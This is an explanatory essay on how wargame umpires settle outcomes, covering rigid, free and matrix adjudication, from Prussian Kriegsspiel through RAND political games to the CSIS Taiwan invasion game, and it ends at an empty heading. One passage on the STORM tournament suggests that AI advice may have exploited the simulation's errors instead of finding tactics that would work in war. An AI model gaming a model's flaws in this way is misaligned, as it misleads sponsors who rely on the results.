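# Rigid, free and matrix adjudication in wargames and their effect on outcomes

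## What a wargame umpire decides

A wargame is a simulated conflict in which people make the decisions and no real forces move. The players form opposing teams, usually Blue and Red, and each team commands imaginary forces in a scenario written by the game's designers. Military staffs and governments use wargames to test plans, train officers and explore possible crises. *The Epistemology of War Gaming* (Rubel, 2006) adopts a definition by the American analyst Peter Perla, in which the players' decisions and the game's events shape each other. A computer simulation without human players is therefore not a wargame, and neither is a field exercise, which uses real troops and ships.

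Many games proceed in turns, each representing a period of imagined time, such as a day or a month. In each turn, a team discusses its situation and writes down a move, which states the actions it orders and usually its reasons and what it hopes to achieve. The moves go to an umpire (many writers say "adjudicator"), who may be one person, a panel or, in some recent games, an AI system. The umpire works out how all sides' moves interact and tells each team as much of the result as it could realistically know. The next turn starts from that result.

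Suppose Blue orders six supply ships through a strait at night with two warships as escort, while Red, in another room, has ordered a submarine to wait at the far end. The orders alone don't determine whether the submarine finds the ships, whether the escorts drive it off if it attacks, or how many ships get through. Blue cannot plan its landing until it knows how much fuel has arrived, and Red cannot plan the submarine's next move until it knows whether the submarine survived. Adjudication settles these questions so that play can continue. *Adjudication in Wargaming for Discovery* (Turnitsa, 2016) treats it as something every wargame's rules must provide for.

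*War Gaming Research Forum Adjudication Approaches* (Burns, Berbrick and colleagues, 2022) summarises a talk by Pete Pellegrino, who leads adjudication for the war gaming department of the US Naval War College. In one large game there, players submitted an average of 683 orders per move, and the umpires had to turn them into one coherent story. When a game fits two moves into a day, umpires have about two hours per move, and sorting the orders into sequence can take a third of that time.

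Armies have argued for two centuries about how umpires should do this. In the 1820s the Prussian army adopted a game by Georg von Reisswitz, a junior officer, in which the umpire rolled dice and read casualties from tables. Later editions grew more complicated, and in 1876 General Julius von Verdy du Vernois proposed dropping the rules and letting experienced umpires decide for themselves. Both practices survive. A third arrived in 1988 with the matrix game, an invention of the game designer Chris Engle, in which players argue for and against a move and the arguments set its chance of success. (The name has nothing to do with the payoff matrices of game theory.)

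### How the umpire reaches a result, and who takes part

In *War Gamers' Handbook*, the Naval War College's guide for its own staff, Burns, DellaVolpe and colleagues classify adjudication methods partly by how the umpire arrives at a result. In rigid adjudication, the umpire follows rules, data and procedures fixed before play. In free adjudication, the umpire relies on professional judgment and experience. They compare rigid adjudication to chess, where the rules alone determine what a move does, and free adjudication to an art show, where the judges have only their own discernment. In semi-rigid adjudication, the rules give a first result, which the lead umpire may modify or overrule.

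In the convoy example, a rigid umpire might look up a submarine attack against two escorts in a table, roll a die and read off three ships sunk. A free umpire, perhaps a retired submariner, might consider the shallow water and the darkness and rule that the submarine fired once before it had to flee. A semi-rigid umpire would start with the table's result of three ships, notice that the table was designed for deep water, and cut the loss to one.

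Burns and colleagues write that rigid methods reduce umpire bias, while free methods are simpler and more flexible. They note that their department often uses free adjudication because its games deal more with campaigns and strategy than with single engagements. Turnitsa adds that free umpires can handle situations the rules didn't foresee, but that the method takes a lot of time and leaves plenty of room for opinion. Semi-rigid adjudication takes even longer, because umpires also have to enter data into a system and wait for the results.

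Adjudication also varies by who takes part. In closed adjudication, the umpires work apart from the players and then announce what happened. In open adjudication, both teams are present for something like a guided discussion, and the *Handbook* says the players determine the result. Red would explain where the submarine was waiting, Blue would explain how its escorts were searching, and the two would agree on the losses. This is a drawback in any game with hidden forces, because Blue now knows where the submarine was.

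Turnitsa instead treats open adjudication as a fourth alternative to the rigid, semi-rigid and free methods, on a single scale from formal to informal. The two-question version fits practice better. Burns and colleagues report that an officer from US Army Futures Command described at the 2022 forum a game that is both semi-rigid and open, with a dense set of rules, experts who supplement them, and adjudication in the open. A hobby board game is also hard to place on a single scale, since it is entirely rigid but the players usually apply the rules themselves, without an umpire.

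Turnitsa describes matrix games as a systematic variation on open adjudication. In his account, a player argues that an action should succeed, the opposition argues that the reasons fail, the referee assigns a probability, and a dice roll decides the result. In terms of who takes part, this is open adjudication with a fixed order of speaking. It sits near the free end of the scale for how results are reached, because the probability comes from judgment rather than a table.

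Reisswitz's game and matrix games both use dice, which can obscure a difference in how the odds are set. The rules of Reisswitz's game fixed the odds before play began, whereas in a matrix game someone chooses them after listening to an argument. At the same forum, Jeff Appleget of the US Naval Postgraduate School listed several ways to choose them, including an umpire's decision, consensus, a vote and an average of probabilities. When an umpire alone chooses the odds, the players supply the arguments but no longer determine the result, and the game is less open than the *Handbook*'s definition suggests.

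### Rulings, results and conclusions

Writers on wargames use "outcome" for different things, and a change of adjudication method need not affect all of them. An outcome can be the ruling on one move, such as "the submarine sank two ships". It can also be the result of the game, meaning the situation when play ends, such as "Blue's landing failed for lack of fuel". Or it can be the conclusion that the sponsor, the organisation that asked for the game, draws from it, such as "the navy needs more escorts".

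A wargame's conclusions can draw on more than the umpire's rulings. According to Burns and colleagues, note-takers at the Naval War College sit with each team, and after the game analysts group what they find in the notes, written moves, surveys and closing discussion into themes. A sponsor may therefore learn from what the players said while planning a move, however the umpire ruled on it.

Rubel's account of one wargame shows the difference between an umpire's ruling and a conclusion drawn from the game. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, the staff of the Japanese Combined Fleet rehearsed the operation as a wargame. When the dice gave American bombers a hit that sank a Japanese carrier, the umpires put the carrier back into play. Rubel thinks they were right, though historians have often cited the decision as a sign of overconfidence. Bombers in level flight had generally proved ineffective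 against ships, and the hit was highly improbable. The planners failed at another point in the game, when someone asked what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese ones while they were attacking Midway. They did not even order extra searches of the area, and the ambush happened in the real battle. Letting the bombers' hit stand would not have fixed this, because the useful warning came from the question.

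His second case, by contrast, is the Naval War College's Global game of 2000, in which Blue's commanders struck first and won an overwhelming victory. The official judgment afterwards was that the game had shown the value of fast, networked command. Rubel, who watched the game, objects that its directors pressed the small group playing the national leadership to approve action unrealistically quickly. If he is right, that conclusion was unfounded even if every ruling on combat was accurate.

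Many rulings can also change while the number of successful moves barely does. Epstein (2026), in *Thumb on the scale*, took 378 scripted moves from nine matrix-style games and had different umpires, most of them AI systems, rule on them again with the original die rolls. In one example, a player claims a 60 per cent chance of success and the die shows 10. The game's published rules set the target at 9 and add 2 to the roll, so the move succeeds. An AI system ruling freely sets the target at 12 and adds nothing, so the move fails. A panel of four AI systems reversed 40 of the 378 rulings made under the published rules, but the number of successful moves only rose from 271 to 279 because most of the reversals cancelled out.

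That comparison does not measure the result of a whole game, as Epstein says, because he kept the players' moves as they were. In live play, a team that loses its convoy gives different orders next turn, and the other side responds to them. After a few turns the two versions of the game have little in common, and nobody could say how much of the difference came from the first ruling and how much from what the players did afterwards.

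### Why nobody can mark the answers

Choosing between methods is difficult because, for most wargames, nobody can check which method gets the right answer. Most wargames concern wars and crises that have not happened, so there is no real convoy to compare with the umpire's ruling. Even an actual war would provide only limited evidence, because it would happen once, with different ships and weather. If the umpire had given the convoy a 70 per cent chance of getting through, its loss in that war would not prove the estimate wrong.

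Some parts of a ruling can be checked against evidence. Mouat (2025), a British wargame designer, cites weapons trials and historical analysis as sources for factors such as missile reliability and the protection that armour gives. He classes politics, morale, influence and cyber operations as unmeasurable. Downes-Martin (2013), in *Adjudication*, argues that the usual methods become unreliable on problems where experience and data are thin, such as information warfare and a regional nuclear conflict. Expertise is of limited help on these problems. Pellegrino told the 2022 forum that officers practise their craft in peacetime and apply it to a theory of war, and he doubted that anyone could tell him from experience how to fight off twenty bombers at sea.

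Practitioners look at qualities they can observe, though none of these guarantees that a ruling is right. Consistency is the simplest to measure. A fixed rule gives the same ruling every time, while Epstein found that AI umpires did not. He adds that a consistent ruling can still be wrong. A table with the wrong loss rate, for example, repeats the same error every turn.

A sponsor's acceptance of a wargame is weak evidence that the game is valid. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) includes acceptance by the sponsor in its working definition of a valid game, but calls the definition insufficient. It also suggests that the true opposite of a valid and useful game is one that "appears valid and deceives the decision maker", and a sponsor would accept that game too.

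Participants at the 2022 forum agreed that the actual aim of adjudication was plausibility, meaning an outcome believable enough for the players to go on planning, rather than a prediction. This is a sensible standard for keeping a game moving, but the convoy could plausibly lose no ships or three, and the landing may depend on which. Rubel concludes only that games can indicate possibilities and likely links between cause and effect. He also complained in 2006 that the field had no accepted criteria for telling a flawed game from a good one.

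The lack of an answer key matters most where argument decides the move, because two qualities of an argument then become hard to tell apart. Its persuasiveness is how far it raises the assessors' estimate that the move will work, whether or not it should. Its soundness is how far its reasons are true and support the chance of success claimed. (Logicians use "sound" for an argument that is valid and has true premises, which is an all-or-nothing matter; here it comes in degrees.)

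Suppose Blue's commander vividly describes how similar escorts once drove off a submarine in an exercise, and the assessors raise the convoy's chances from 50 to 80 per cent. The 30-point rise measures how persuasive his story is. Whether his argument is sound depends on whether the exercise went as he says, and whether success there, perhaps in deep water and daylight, justifies expecting 80 per cent in a shallow strait at night. A supply officer who points out that the escorts will be low on fuel by then may have a better argument but fail to change the estimate.

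Persuasiveness is easy to measure, at least in principle, by asking assessors for their estimates before and after they hear an argument. Soundness is harder to measure because, even when the facts can be checked, getting from them to "80 per cent" usually takes judgment. The two may well go together, since if assessors respond mainly to true and relevant reasons, the arguments that move them should mostly be sound. The same problem arises in free adjudication, where the umpire also hears players make their case. A printed table gives the same number however well players argue, though its designers had to persuade others of that number when they wrote the table.

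## Outcomes set by rules, tables and dice

In Reisswitz's game of 1824, two teams of perhaps four to six officers played against each other. The umpire gave each team troops and an objective, such as driving the enemy from a defensive position. Each turn represented two minutes. The players wrote orders to their units and messages to their teammates and handed them all to the umpire. Only the umpire moved the troops, which were small blocks on a large-scale map, and he moved them according to how he judged real troops would understand the orders. He could delay a message by a turn or two to represent the rider's travel time, and he showed only those troops that both sides could see.

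Printed rules governed how far troops moved and how many men they lost. In one turn, a cavalry squadron could cover 400 paces of open ground, 250 of light forest or 100 uphill. When units fought, the umpire chose among five specially made dice. One was for line infantry firing in the open and another for skirmishers firing from cover, while artillery had separate dice for good and bad conditions. In hand-to-hand fighting, the umpire chose the die according to the odds, from an even fight up to four against one.

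The umpire counted losses in points. A half-battalion of 450 infantry had 90 points, so each point stood for five men, and a squadron of 90 riders had 60 points, so each stood for one and a half riders. Suppose the two units fight, and the dice give losses of 15 points for the infantry and 10 for the cavalry. The umpire moves a pin for each unit down a printed loss sheet. The squadron has lost 15 riders, but its block stays as it is. The infantry has lost 75 men, a sixth of its strength, so the umpire swaps its block for a shorter one marked 5/6. This opens a gap in the line that enemy troops can pass through. Another 15 points would bring a block marked 4/6 and a wider gap. After a third such loss, the umpire would remove the unit from the map, since a half-battalion that had lost half its men usually fled.

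Numbers like these go out of date. By 1862 the Prussian army had replaced its muskets with breech-loading rifles, which could cause casualties at 900 paces instead of 400, and Wilhelm von Tschischwitz published new rules to match. Cavalry charging across open ground at 400 paces a turn would spend one turn under musket fire but more than two under rifle fire. An officer who kept practising with the old figures would have learned to greatly underestimate how dangerous it was to charge infantry.

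Even this game was not entirely rigid. The umpire interpreted orders and decided anything the rules did not cover, so the job needed an experienced officer. The game was also slow, which later led to a backlash against the rules.

### Combat tables and computer models

Modern board wargames usually settle fighting with a combat results table. The designer gives every unit a strength. The attacker divides the total strength of the attacking units by the defender's, finds the column for those odds, rolls a die and reads off the result. In *Four Lost Battles*, a commercial game about Napoleonic warfare, a roll of 1 makes the defender retreat at odds of three to one and destroys the defender at four to one. Destroying the defender takes odds of five to one on a roll of 2 and six to one on a roll of 3.

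The same game's bombardment table is small enough to work through in full. Mud subtracts 2 from the die roll, a charge planned for the same turn adds 1, and firing from three map spaces away halves the guns' strength. For guns with a strength of 8, the six possible rolls divide among the outcomes as follows.

| Conditions | No effect | Target retreats | Target loses a unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close range, dry ground | 0 | 4 | 2 |
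| Close range, dry ground, charge to follow | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Close range, mud | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Three spaces away, dry ground | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Three spaces away, mud | 5 | 1 | 0 |

A player can tell from these rows to bring the guns close, wait for dry ground and charge as soon as they have fired. The table has no modifier for tired gunners, so wearing them out beforehand would not change the roll.

Rules can also set outcomes without chance. The British engineer F. W. Lanchester modelled attrition with two equations in which each side loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If B and R are the two sides' numbers and their soldiers are equally effective, then dB/dt = −kR and dR/dt = −kB. Dividing one equation by the other gives B dB = R dR, so B² − R² stays constant, which is Lanchester's square law. A force of 100 that fights a force of 80 to the finish therefore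 always has √(100² − 80²) = 60 survivors. Brian McCue's book *Beyond Lanchester* focuses on this determinism, which a notice from the Dupuy Institute calls a neglected shortcoming of Lanchester's work.

Whether rules are deterministic or random affects how people plan. A commander who knows that 100 always beats 80 can attack without keeping a reserve. If the same attack sometimes fails, a reserve becomes useful. However, random rules also mean that one game's result may be luck. Appleget told the 2022 forum that dice remove ambiguity but can strike people as inappropriately random.

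A computer can apply many more rules than a human umpire with a table. Charles Starkey, a software engineer at Group W, explained at the forum how his team used the military simulation STORM (the Synthetic Theater Operations Research Model) to adjudicate a wargame. As Burns and colleagues summarise it, STORM simulates a campaign in the air, in space, on land and at sea, including supplies, repairs, weather and chance. Players point and click to give orders, the simulation normally advances 12 hours, and the players see the results and give new orders. The early version could simulate 30 days of ground combat, with ten brigades on each side, within seconds.

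STORM relies on a second, more detailed model to calculate losses in ground combat. Analysts first use that model to simulate an imaginary 48-hour battle under set conditions, and record which weapons destroyed what and how much ammunition they used. They use these records to calculate coefficients, which STORM applies to the forces that meet in the game. STORM also needs tables of weapons, sensors and the probability that a shot destroys its target. If the detailed simulation overstates a gun's effectiveness, the coefficients will too, and players have no easy way to discover the error.

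### Which plans do well

Rigid adjudication favours plans that exploit the tables. In *Four Lost Battles*, a player attacking with eleven strength points against three has good reason to add a twelfth, because it raises the odds to four to one, which can destroy the defender. This assumes that the rules round odds down, as many such games do. In a real battle the twelfth point would hardly matter. Some enthusiasts who still play Reisswitz's game advise newcomers not to read the rules, to discourage this kind of calculation. Pellegrino, however, stressed at the forum that players need to know the rules of adjudication to know how to play.

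Computer models raise the same problem. Starkey's team used the model STORM to run a 30-game tournament between an expert wargamer and a person advised by AI. In the first round, the expert lost 94 aircraft and the advised player lost one. The AI may have found better tactics, or its advice may have suited STORM and its errors better than it would suit a war, since STORM's interface also accepts orders from software for training AI agents.

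Players who make the same move get the same odds, whoever they are, so an admiral and a lieutenant who each attack at two to one use the same column of the combat results table. Players can still argue over how to interpret the rules. Appleget warned that combat results tables get complex quickly and often need "rule lawyers" to explain them to the players.

Under rigid adjudication, a factor affects the outcome only if the rules or tables include it. Craig Koerner, whose Halsey Alfa group at the Naval War College uses tables semi-rigidly, gave the example of a headquarters so overwhelmed that it fails to notice a vulnerable enemy unit slipping past, which he called "incredibly hard to model". If the rules leave this out, a player who spends resources on false alarms to overwhelm the enemy's staff gets no benefit from them. Burns and colleagues report a similar gap for information operations,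 because no tables cover their effect on public opinion.

Designers can fill such a gap by writing another rule. For the game Ender's Rise, the Marine Corps Warfighting Laboratory invented a "Q-score" that rated how well Red had worked out what Blue was doing. Red had to name its targets and aim points, and the result against each target depended on the score. Concealment therefore affected the results, but the team that wrote the score had decided by how much.

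### The Naval War College between the wars

This matters most when a navy takes lessons from its games. Between 1919 and 1941 the US Navy changed from a fleet built around battleships to one built around aircraft carriers, and Friedman argues in *Winning a Future War* (2018) that wargames at the Naval War College made an enormous and perhaps decisive contribution. According to *The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2023), the games' rules included hit probabilities from real tests of bombers and naval guns. Friedman's appendix on the aircraft rules has separate headings for bombing, bombs against carriers, torpedo bombing, air combat, anti-aircraft fire and aircraft reliability.

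Any one of these rules could have changed what students learned about carriers. If the designers had taken the hit rate for level bombing from trials against a ship on a steady course, students who sent level bombers against a manoeuvring fleet would have won. They would have come to trust a method that, as Rubel notes in his account of Midway, had generally proved ineffective against ships. If the designers had instead made anti-aircraft fire too effective, carriers would have looked like a poor investment, and more games under the same rules would only have strengthened that impression.

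If Friedman is right about the games' influence, their aircraft rules cannot have been so wrong that they hid the carrier's value, though they need not have been accurate. The navy was also running large exercises with real ships in these years, so it is harder to tell how much it learned from the games alone. In an interview with the Hoover Institution, Friedman said the navy had wanted his history as a complement to earlier work on those exercises, and that the two were obviously connected.

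### Twenty-four invasions of Taiwan

Cancian and colleagues recently designed a game with rigid adjudication at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy research organisation in Washington, to analyse a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2026. They ran it 24 times. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion but lost many ships, aircraft and lives.

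Cancian and colleagues chose rules over personal judgment mainly because other people can inspect rules. They argue that if two experts disagree about whether a landing would succeed, there is little basis for deciding who is right. With a rule, a critic can at least point to the number that seems wrong. The rules also stayed the same across games, so the team could change one assumption and compare the results.

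The team built the rules in two ways. The first, which it calls the method of history, takes figures from comparable past operations, so China's capacity to land troops was based on Normandy, Okinawa and the Falklands. The second builds up from the probability that one weapon destroys one target. The method of history accounts for confusion and friction, which is why a tank battalion in the game should not advance at a tank's top speed. It offers little help with new weapons. When the team wrote its report, for example, it knew of no precedent for a mass attack with precision-guided ballistic missiles on defended targets. The second method can handle new weapons but leaves out morale. The team says designers can take the probabilities from experts where evidence is lacking, so some of the judgment it wanted to avoid still enters the game before play begins.

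Their rule for a supersonic anti-ship missile combines both methods. A missile skimming the sea comes into the ship's view about 20 kilometres away, roughly 30 seconds before impact, so the defenders have one chance to fire two interceptors at it. The calculation then has four steps:

1. The missile works properly 85 per cent of the time.
2. Each interceptor has a 70 per cent chance of stopping it. Both fail 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 per cent of the time.
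3. The missile's guidance works in the final approach 90 per cent of the time.
4. The ship's last defences, including electronic jamming, fail 30 per cent of the time.

Multiplying 0.85 × 0.09 × 0.90 × 0.30 gives about 2 per cent, or one hit for every 48 missiles fired.

Each step is based on evidence, but the team still had to choose the number. For the first step, the cited launch records show 25 failures in 307 attempts for one type of cruise missile (8 per cent) and 4 in 39 for another (10 per cent). The team used 15 per cent to cover other malfunctions as well. Its sources for the interceptors differ much more. One gives 70 per cent, another gives 82 per cent from tests against ballistic missiles, and a third gives a range from 50 to 100 per cent. Changing only the interceptor figure has a large effect on the result.

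| Chance that one interceptor works | Chance that both fail | Hits per 100 missiles fired |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 5.7 |
| 70% | 9% | 2.1 |
| 82% | 3% | 0.7 |

The highest of these hit rates is nearly eight times the lowest, and all three interceptor figures fall within the published estimates. The team also allowed for a 5 per cent chance that the defenders would fail to detect the attack. Even if the ship's last defences still worked in that case, about 23 missiles in 100 would hit, which raises the average hit rate from about 2 per cent to about 3 per cent.

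Cancian and colleagues thought 70 per cent interception was optimistic and also ran a case with less effective interception. This supports one of their main findings, that surface ships are extremely vulnerable. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships, and weaker interceptors would presumably have increased those losses. The effect on who wins is harder to guess, because weaker interceptors would also help American missiles sink the invasion fleet if the same odds protect Chinese ships.

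Whether the rules let a particular American missile hit ships could matter more than any of these percentages. The report concludes that bombers firing long-range anti-ship missiles defeat the invasion fastest and with the fewest American losses. Its top procurement priority is to buy more of these missiles and to give existing missiles the ability to hit ships. If the rules assume an existing missile already has that ability, the bombers start the war with more usable weapons, and the invasion fleet is in more danger from the first day. Other assumptions were just as important. For instance, American fighters could not take an effective part without American bases in Japan, and no other assumption mattered if Taiwan surrendered early.

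Running the game 24 times showed how much the outcome depended on the players, on luck and on the assumptions that the team varied, but it could not reveal an error in a rule common to every run. About 90 per cent of aircraft losses happened on the ground, so the report recommends stronger shelters and more widely spread air bases. That advice depends partly on the rule for how many ballistic missiles it takes to cover an airfield, and an error in that rule would have affected every game that used it.

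The players also commanded only military forces. They could not negotiate or decide to use nuclear weapons, and the game did not test whether China might do better with a blockade than with a landing. CSIS later ran a separate blockade game 26 times, according to its *Report Launch*.

*Dangerous Straits* (2022) describes another Taiwan game, by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), also a Washington research organisation. Cancian and colleagues call it a seminar game, and Appleget told the forum that a facilitator and a panel of experts usually adjudicate games of that kind. Comparing its results with those of the CSIS game cannot show what rigid adjudication changed, because the two games also differed in many other ways. CNAS set its invasion in 2027 and played once, with one group of players and one set of assumptions. Its game also concentrated on alliances, nuclear signals and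 escalation, which the CSIS players could not control.

### Does more detail make a game more rigorous?

Cancian and colleagues argue for quantitative rules in games meant for analysis. They follow the approach of Jon Compton, whom they describe as the main proponent of analytic wargaming. Designers build models from evidence, experts check the design, and a small group plays the game repeatedly. The models make the assumptions explicit, and the players supply decisions that a simulation alone would miss. Cancian and colleagues accept that the result is not a prediction, but they think policymakers can reasonably use the range of outcomes when choosing between policies.

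Jeremy Sepinsky, the lead wargame designer at the research organisation CNA, argued at the 2022 forum that better combat models do little to make a game more accurate. In his view, the largest error comes from the players, who cannot predict their own future decisions. Even the officials who would be in charge might choose differently in a real war. In the earlier example of the convoy in the strait, a better model might narrow the expected losses from one to four ships down to two or three. That would not make the game's result more realistic if the real admiral would have taken another route.

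His argument is strong against using a wargame to forecast a war. It is weaker against using one to test whether stronger aircraft shelters would save aircraft, because a team can run the game with many groups of players and see whether the shelters help most of them. The numbers for missiles and shelters do need to be roughly right for this. Peter Perla would give this work to other methods. In his "cycle of research", wargames raise questions, and military exercises and mathematical analysis then investigate them. The CSIS authors reply that a game can serve either purpose, and that problems arise when people design it for one and use it for the other.

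Other speakers at the forum distrusted detail because it could make a model look more reliable than it was. According to Burns and colleagues, Appleget said that spreadsheets seem more precise and linked computer simulations seem more realistic, though the simulations can fail at many levels. Participants also warned against believing that a model of complex warfare could give a better answer than one informed by experts. Will Startin, who designs wargames for the Navy Warfare Development Command, thought that relying too much on models could mislead designers, but that some games needed them to meet their objectives.

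The strongest point in favour of rules is that outsiders can inspect them, but this is not always true of larger models. Anyone can redo the CSIS missile calculation with a different interceptor, but very few people could rework STORM's coefficients, which come from another simulation. Cancian and colleagues reject STORM for public analysis, arguing that its results are classified and that analysts run it only once. The second objection is about how people use the model, since Starkey's team played 30 games with it. The first is more serious, because critics who cannot see a model's assumptions have to trust its authors, much as players trust an expert umpire.

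Pellegrino argued that expert umpires follow rules too, but unwritten ones built from their own experience. A written rule may be no more accurate, but designers can change it and leave everything else alone. If a critic thinks a figure of 70 per cent is too high, for example, the designers can change it to 50 and play again.

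## Outcomes set by an expert umpire

Free adjudication grew out of complaints by Prussian officers about the rules of their own wargames. The most systematic critic was Klemens Meckel, a lieutenant and veteran of the Franco-Prussian War, who published a study of wargames in 1873. Schuurman (2019), in *A Game of Contexts*, retells one of his examples. Three Red platoons cross an open field to attack two Blue platoons, which fire at them from a strong defensive position. Red loses a third of its men on the way, which leaves the two sides equal in number, and the usual rules then gave Red a good chance of winning. Meckel thought this completely unrealistic, because Red's morale would have suffered long before its losses reached a third. He warned that such results gave young officers illusions that their first real battle would destroy.

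Meckel blamed the habit of settling a whole attack with one calculation. He wanted the umpire to stop after each round of fighting, consider the losses and the mood of the troops, and then use his judgment to choose the column in the combat table that set the odds for the next dice roll. If Red's attack was faltering, the umpire could cut its chances from "medium" to "small" and then to "smallest".

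Meckel also complained that calculating losses in detail slowed the game down and added little realism. He said few officers would take the trouble to learn the rules, so the army was short of umpires, and some of those it had were bored or incapable. He also thought the rules hindered good umpires who wanted to teach the players what they knew about war. Schuurman points out that Meckel's own proposal can't have made the game faster, since the umpire now had to consult the tables several times per attack.

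In 1876 Julius von Verdy du Vernois, who had headed the General Staff's intelligence section during the war with France, proposed a simpler game without dice, tables or detailed rules. His model was the staff ride, an exercise in which officers travelled over real ground and commanded imaginary troops by written order. The umpire decided the battles as he saw fit, but had to give his reasons in the discussion afterwards. Verdy moved this exercise onto a map. The two teams still sat in separate rooms and wrote orders, and the umpire still measured marches with a ruler, but he decided every fight by his own estimate of the conditions.

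Verdy's book follows one imaginary game near Leipzig and contains no manual. In the game, a small force of infantry, cavalry and guns has to protect a division's flank and scout an occupied town. After each step Verdy comments on what happened, often by explaining what a commander should have done instead. Players were supposed to learn from the umpire's commentary, so exact casualty counts mattered less.

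Free adjudication suited the way the army wanted its officers to think. Under the doctrine later known as mission tactics, a commander told his subordinates what to achieve and left them to decide how. They had to recognise when a general rule did not fit the situation, and Schuurman argues that a game run on free judgment gave them better practice at this than one run on fixed rules. Many players had already reached the same conclusion. Verdy's wargame club had made similar changes nearly twenty years earlier, and Meckel described players as "emancipating themselves from the rules".

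Historians disagree about how far the rules disappeared. Schuurman writes that most later German wargames followed Verdy. Henning (2021), in *"Game on!" A research project on the Prussian Kriegsspiel*, examined 18 Prussian rulebooks published between 1824 and 1903 and found that 16 used dice, one left the choice to the umpire and one did not use them. Her count corrects the idea that free adjudication simply replaced dice after 1875. However, it probably underestimates free games, because people who play without rules have little need of a rulebook, and the 18 do not include Verdy's book.

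Several contemporaries immediately identified the free game's main weakness, its need for very good umpires. They wrote that it might suit the General Staff but that ordinary regiments would do better with rules. In 1884, a reviewer of the English edition of Verdy's book wrote in The Spectator that the game's value depended almost entirely on the umpire, and that a good umpire was probably as rare as a good commander. The American general Farrand Sayre still preferred the free game, observing that the Germans had found the rigid version too great a strain on their patience and that Americans had less patience than Germans.

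### Political games at RAND

A similar dispute broke out in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a Californian research organisation funded by the US Air Force. Two of its divisions each designed a game about the Cold War, in which players might threaten an ally or offer a treaty as well as move troops. The mathematicians wanted to express political behaviour in numbers and analyse it with game theory. The social scientists thought it ludicrous to leave out history, culture and psychology, and built a looser game in which people used their judgment.

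According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a history of the two games, the mathematicians failed because they could not turn human behaviour into useful and accurate numbers. The social scientists also objected that a formal game only hid judgment in its variables. Someone has to decide, for instance, how many points to deduct for a broken alliance, and the players then treat that opinion as a fact of the game.

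Goldhamer and Speier (1959), in *Some Observations on Political Gaming*, describe what the social scientists learned from five years of this work. They thought political games were useful for education, for testing a strategy before it was used in practice, and for finding questions that needed research. Expert knowledge replaced many of the rules that a rigid game would use. Every player had spent time in the country whose government he represented, and Goldhamer and Speier note that the players knew many members of its ruling groups personally.

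The mathematicians' game led to nuclear war several times, but the social scientists' game never did. In one session of the mathematicians' game, the United States and the Soviet Union dropped hydrogen bombs on each other in their opening moves, and a third player, representing an invented Middle East, then occupied both. W. P. Davison, one of the social scientists, recalled that players in their game felt a crushing responsibility, and that people who had called for bold policies in their publications became as cautious as the governments they had criticised.

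The games had different players and simplified the world to different degrees, so this difference should not be credited to the umpires. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* attributes the restraint to realism, which engaged the players' emotions.

The social scientists' approach spread to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the State Department. In *Political Gaming*, Bloomfield (1959) told the US Army War College that military schools were also experimenting with it, although people still found it odd that grown men would play such games.

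At RAND, a version that gave more weight to military force became known as the free-form game. William Jones helped the economist Thomas Schelling develop it in the mid-1950s, and *On Free-Form Gaming* (Jones, 1985) describes the method. Two teams receive a scenario and a book of facts, and write their moves in ordinary prose because no model requires a particular format. A control group then judges what would probably have happened in reality. It also plays every other country and agency that matters, supplies the intelligence reports and decides on natural events.

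This freedom makes the games hard to compare. People who play twice bring what they learned the first time, while new players bring different knowledge and try different things. Jones concluded that a detailed, mechanical comparison across several games was impossible, though analysts could still see whether a proposed measure survived in most of them. Shubik and Brewer (1971) report in *Methodological Advances in Political Gaming* that harsher critics called free-form games unscientific because nobody can replicate them. Shubik and Brewer add that rigid games have the opposite fault, since players cannot normally explore a possibility that the designers left out.

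### Seven seconds per order

The Naval War College still relies on expert umpires for its large analytic games. Burns and colleagues summarise a talk to the 2022 forum in which Pellegrino explained what the umpires do between moves. His example was Global 14B, which had 683 orders per move.

The orders reach the umpires through an internal system that resembles email with maps. The umpires usually share a room and may sit in groups by type of warfare, by region, or as the headquarters one level below the players. They first sort the orders by domain, such as sea or air, and arrange them in time to see where Blue and Red forces will meet. In the convoy example, someone notices at this stage that Blue's supply ships enter the strait at two in the morning and that Red's submarine has been waiting there since midnight.

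The experts then talk through the encounter. A submariner might argue that the escorts would hear nothing in such shallow water, and an officer who had commanded escorts might disagree. The players don't hear this discussion and normally never meet the experts. Once the umpires agree on a result, they decide how much each team would know about it and write a situation report. Blue may learn that two ships have stopped answering the radio, but not why. In Global 14B, the umpires turned the 683 orders into 214 items of feedback.

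The schedule leaves little time for argument. A typical game lasts five days, but briefings fill most of the first and closing discussions take up the last. With two moves a day, the umpires' two hours fall in the middle of the day, and a late result delays the next move. After sorting the orders, they may have only 80 minutes left, or about seven seconds per order. Ten groups working in parallel would have 70 seconds per order. Many orders presumably never bring anyone into contact with the enemy and need little thought, but one difficult encounter could use up the time for fifty others. A game with one move a day gives the umpires longer but may tire everyone out.

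The players then criticize the situation report in detail. They know only their own side's part of the story, so they may see incompetence in a result that makes sense to the umpires. Both groups are experts, and each may conclude that the other doesn't understand the subject. Pellegrino calls this "SME-on-SME violence" (SME means subject matter expert). Some players decide that the game is unrealistic and stop taking it seriously.

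Sepinsky was more optimistic about experts who disagree. He told the same forum that they share what they know, debate it and eventually compromise on a plausible outcome. He said that confidence in the outcome should increase with the number of experts and their knowledge. This works best when the experts have learned different things, because six officers who served in the same kind of ship may agree quickly and share the same mistake.

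An umpire who is short of time can also announce a result without working it out, for example that four of the six ships in a convoy got through. Wargamers call this a hand wave. It may do no harm if the game is about diplomacy and the convoy is a detail. Weuve, Perla and colleagues (2004) write in *Wargame Pathologies* that, in rigid games, a simple model of air combat may be good enough for a study of supply but not for a game about air combat. Similarly, a hand wave becomes a failure when the sponsor later draws a conclusion about whatever the umpire decided that way.

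Hand waves also damage trust. Weuve and colleagues cite Perla's advice to tell players the range of possible results and their rough likelihood, so that they accept an unlikely loss as bad luck rather than a plot by the control team. After a hand wave, nobody can give players that range, because nobody worked it out. Analysts have the same problem explaining the result after the game.

### New ideas and old experience

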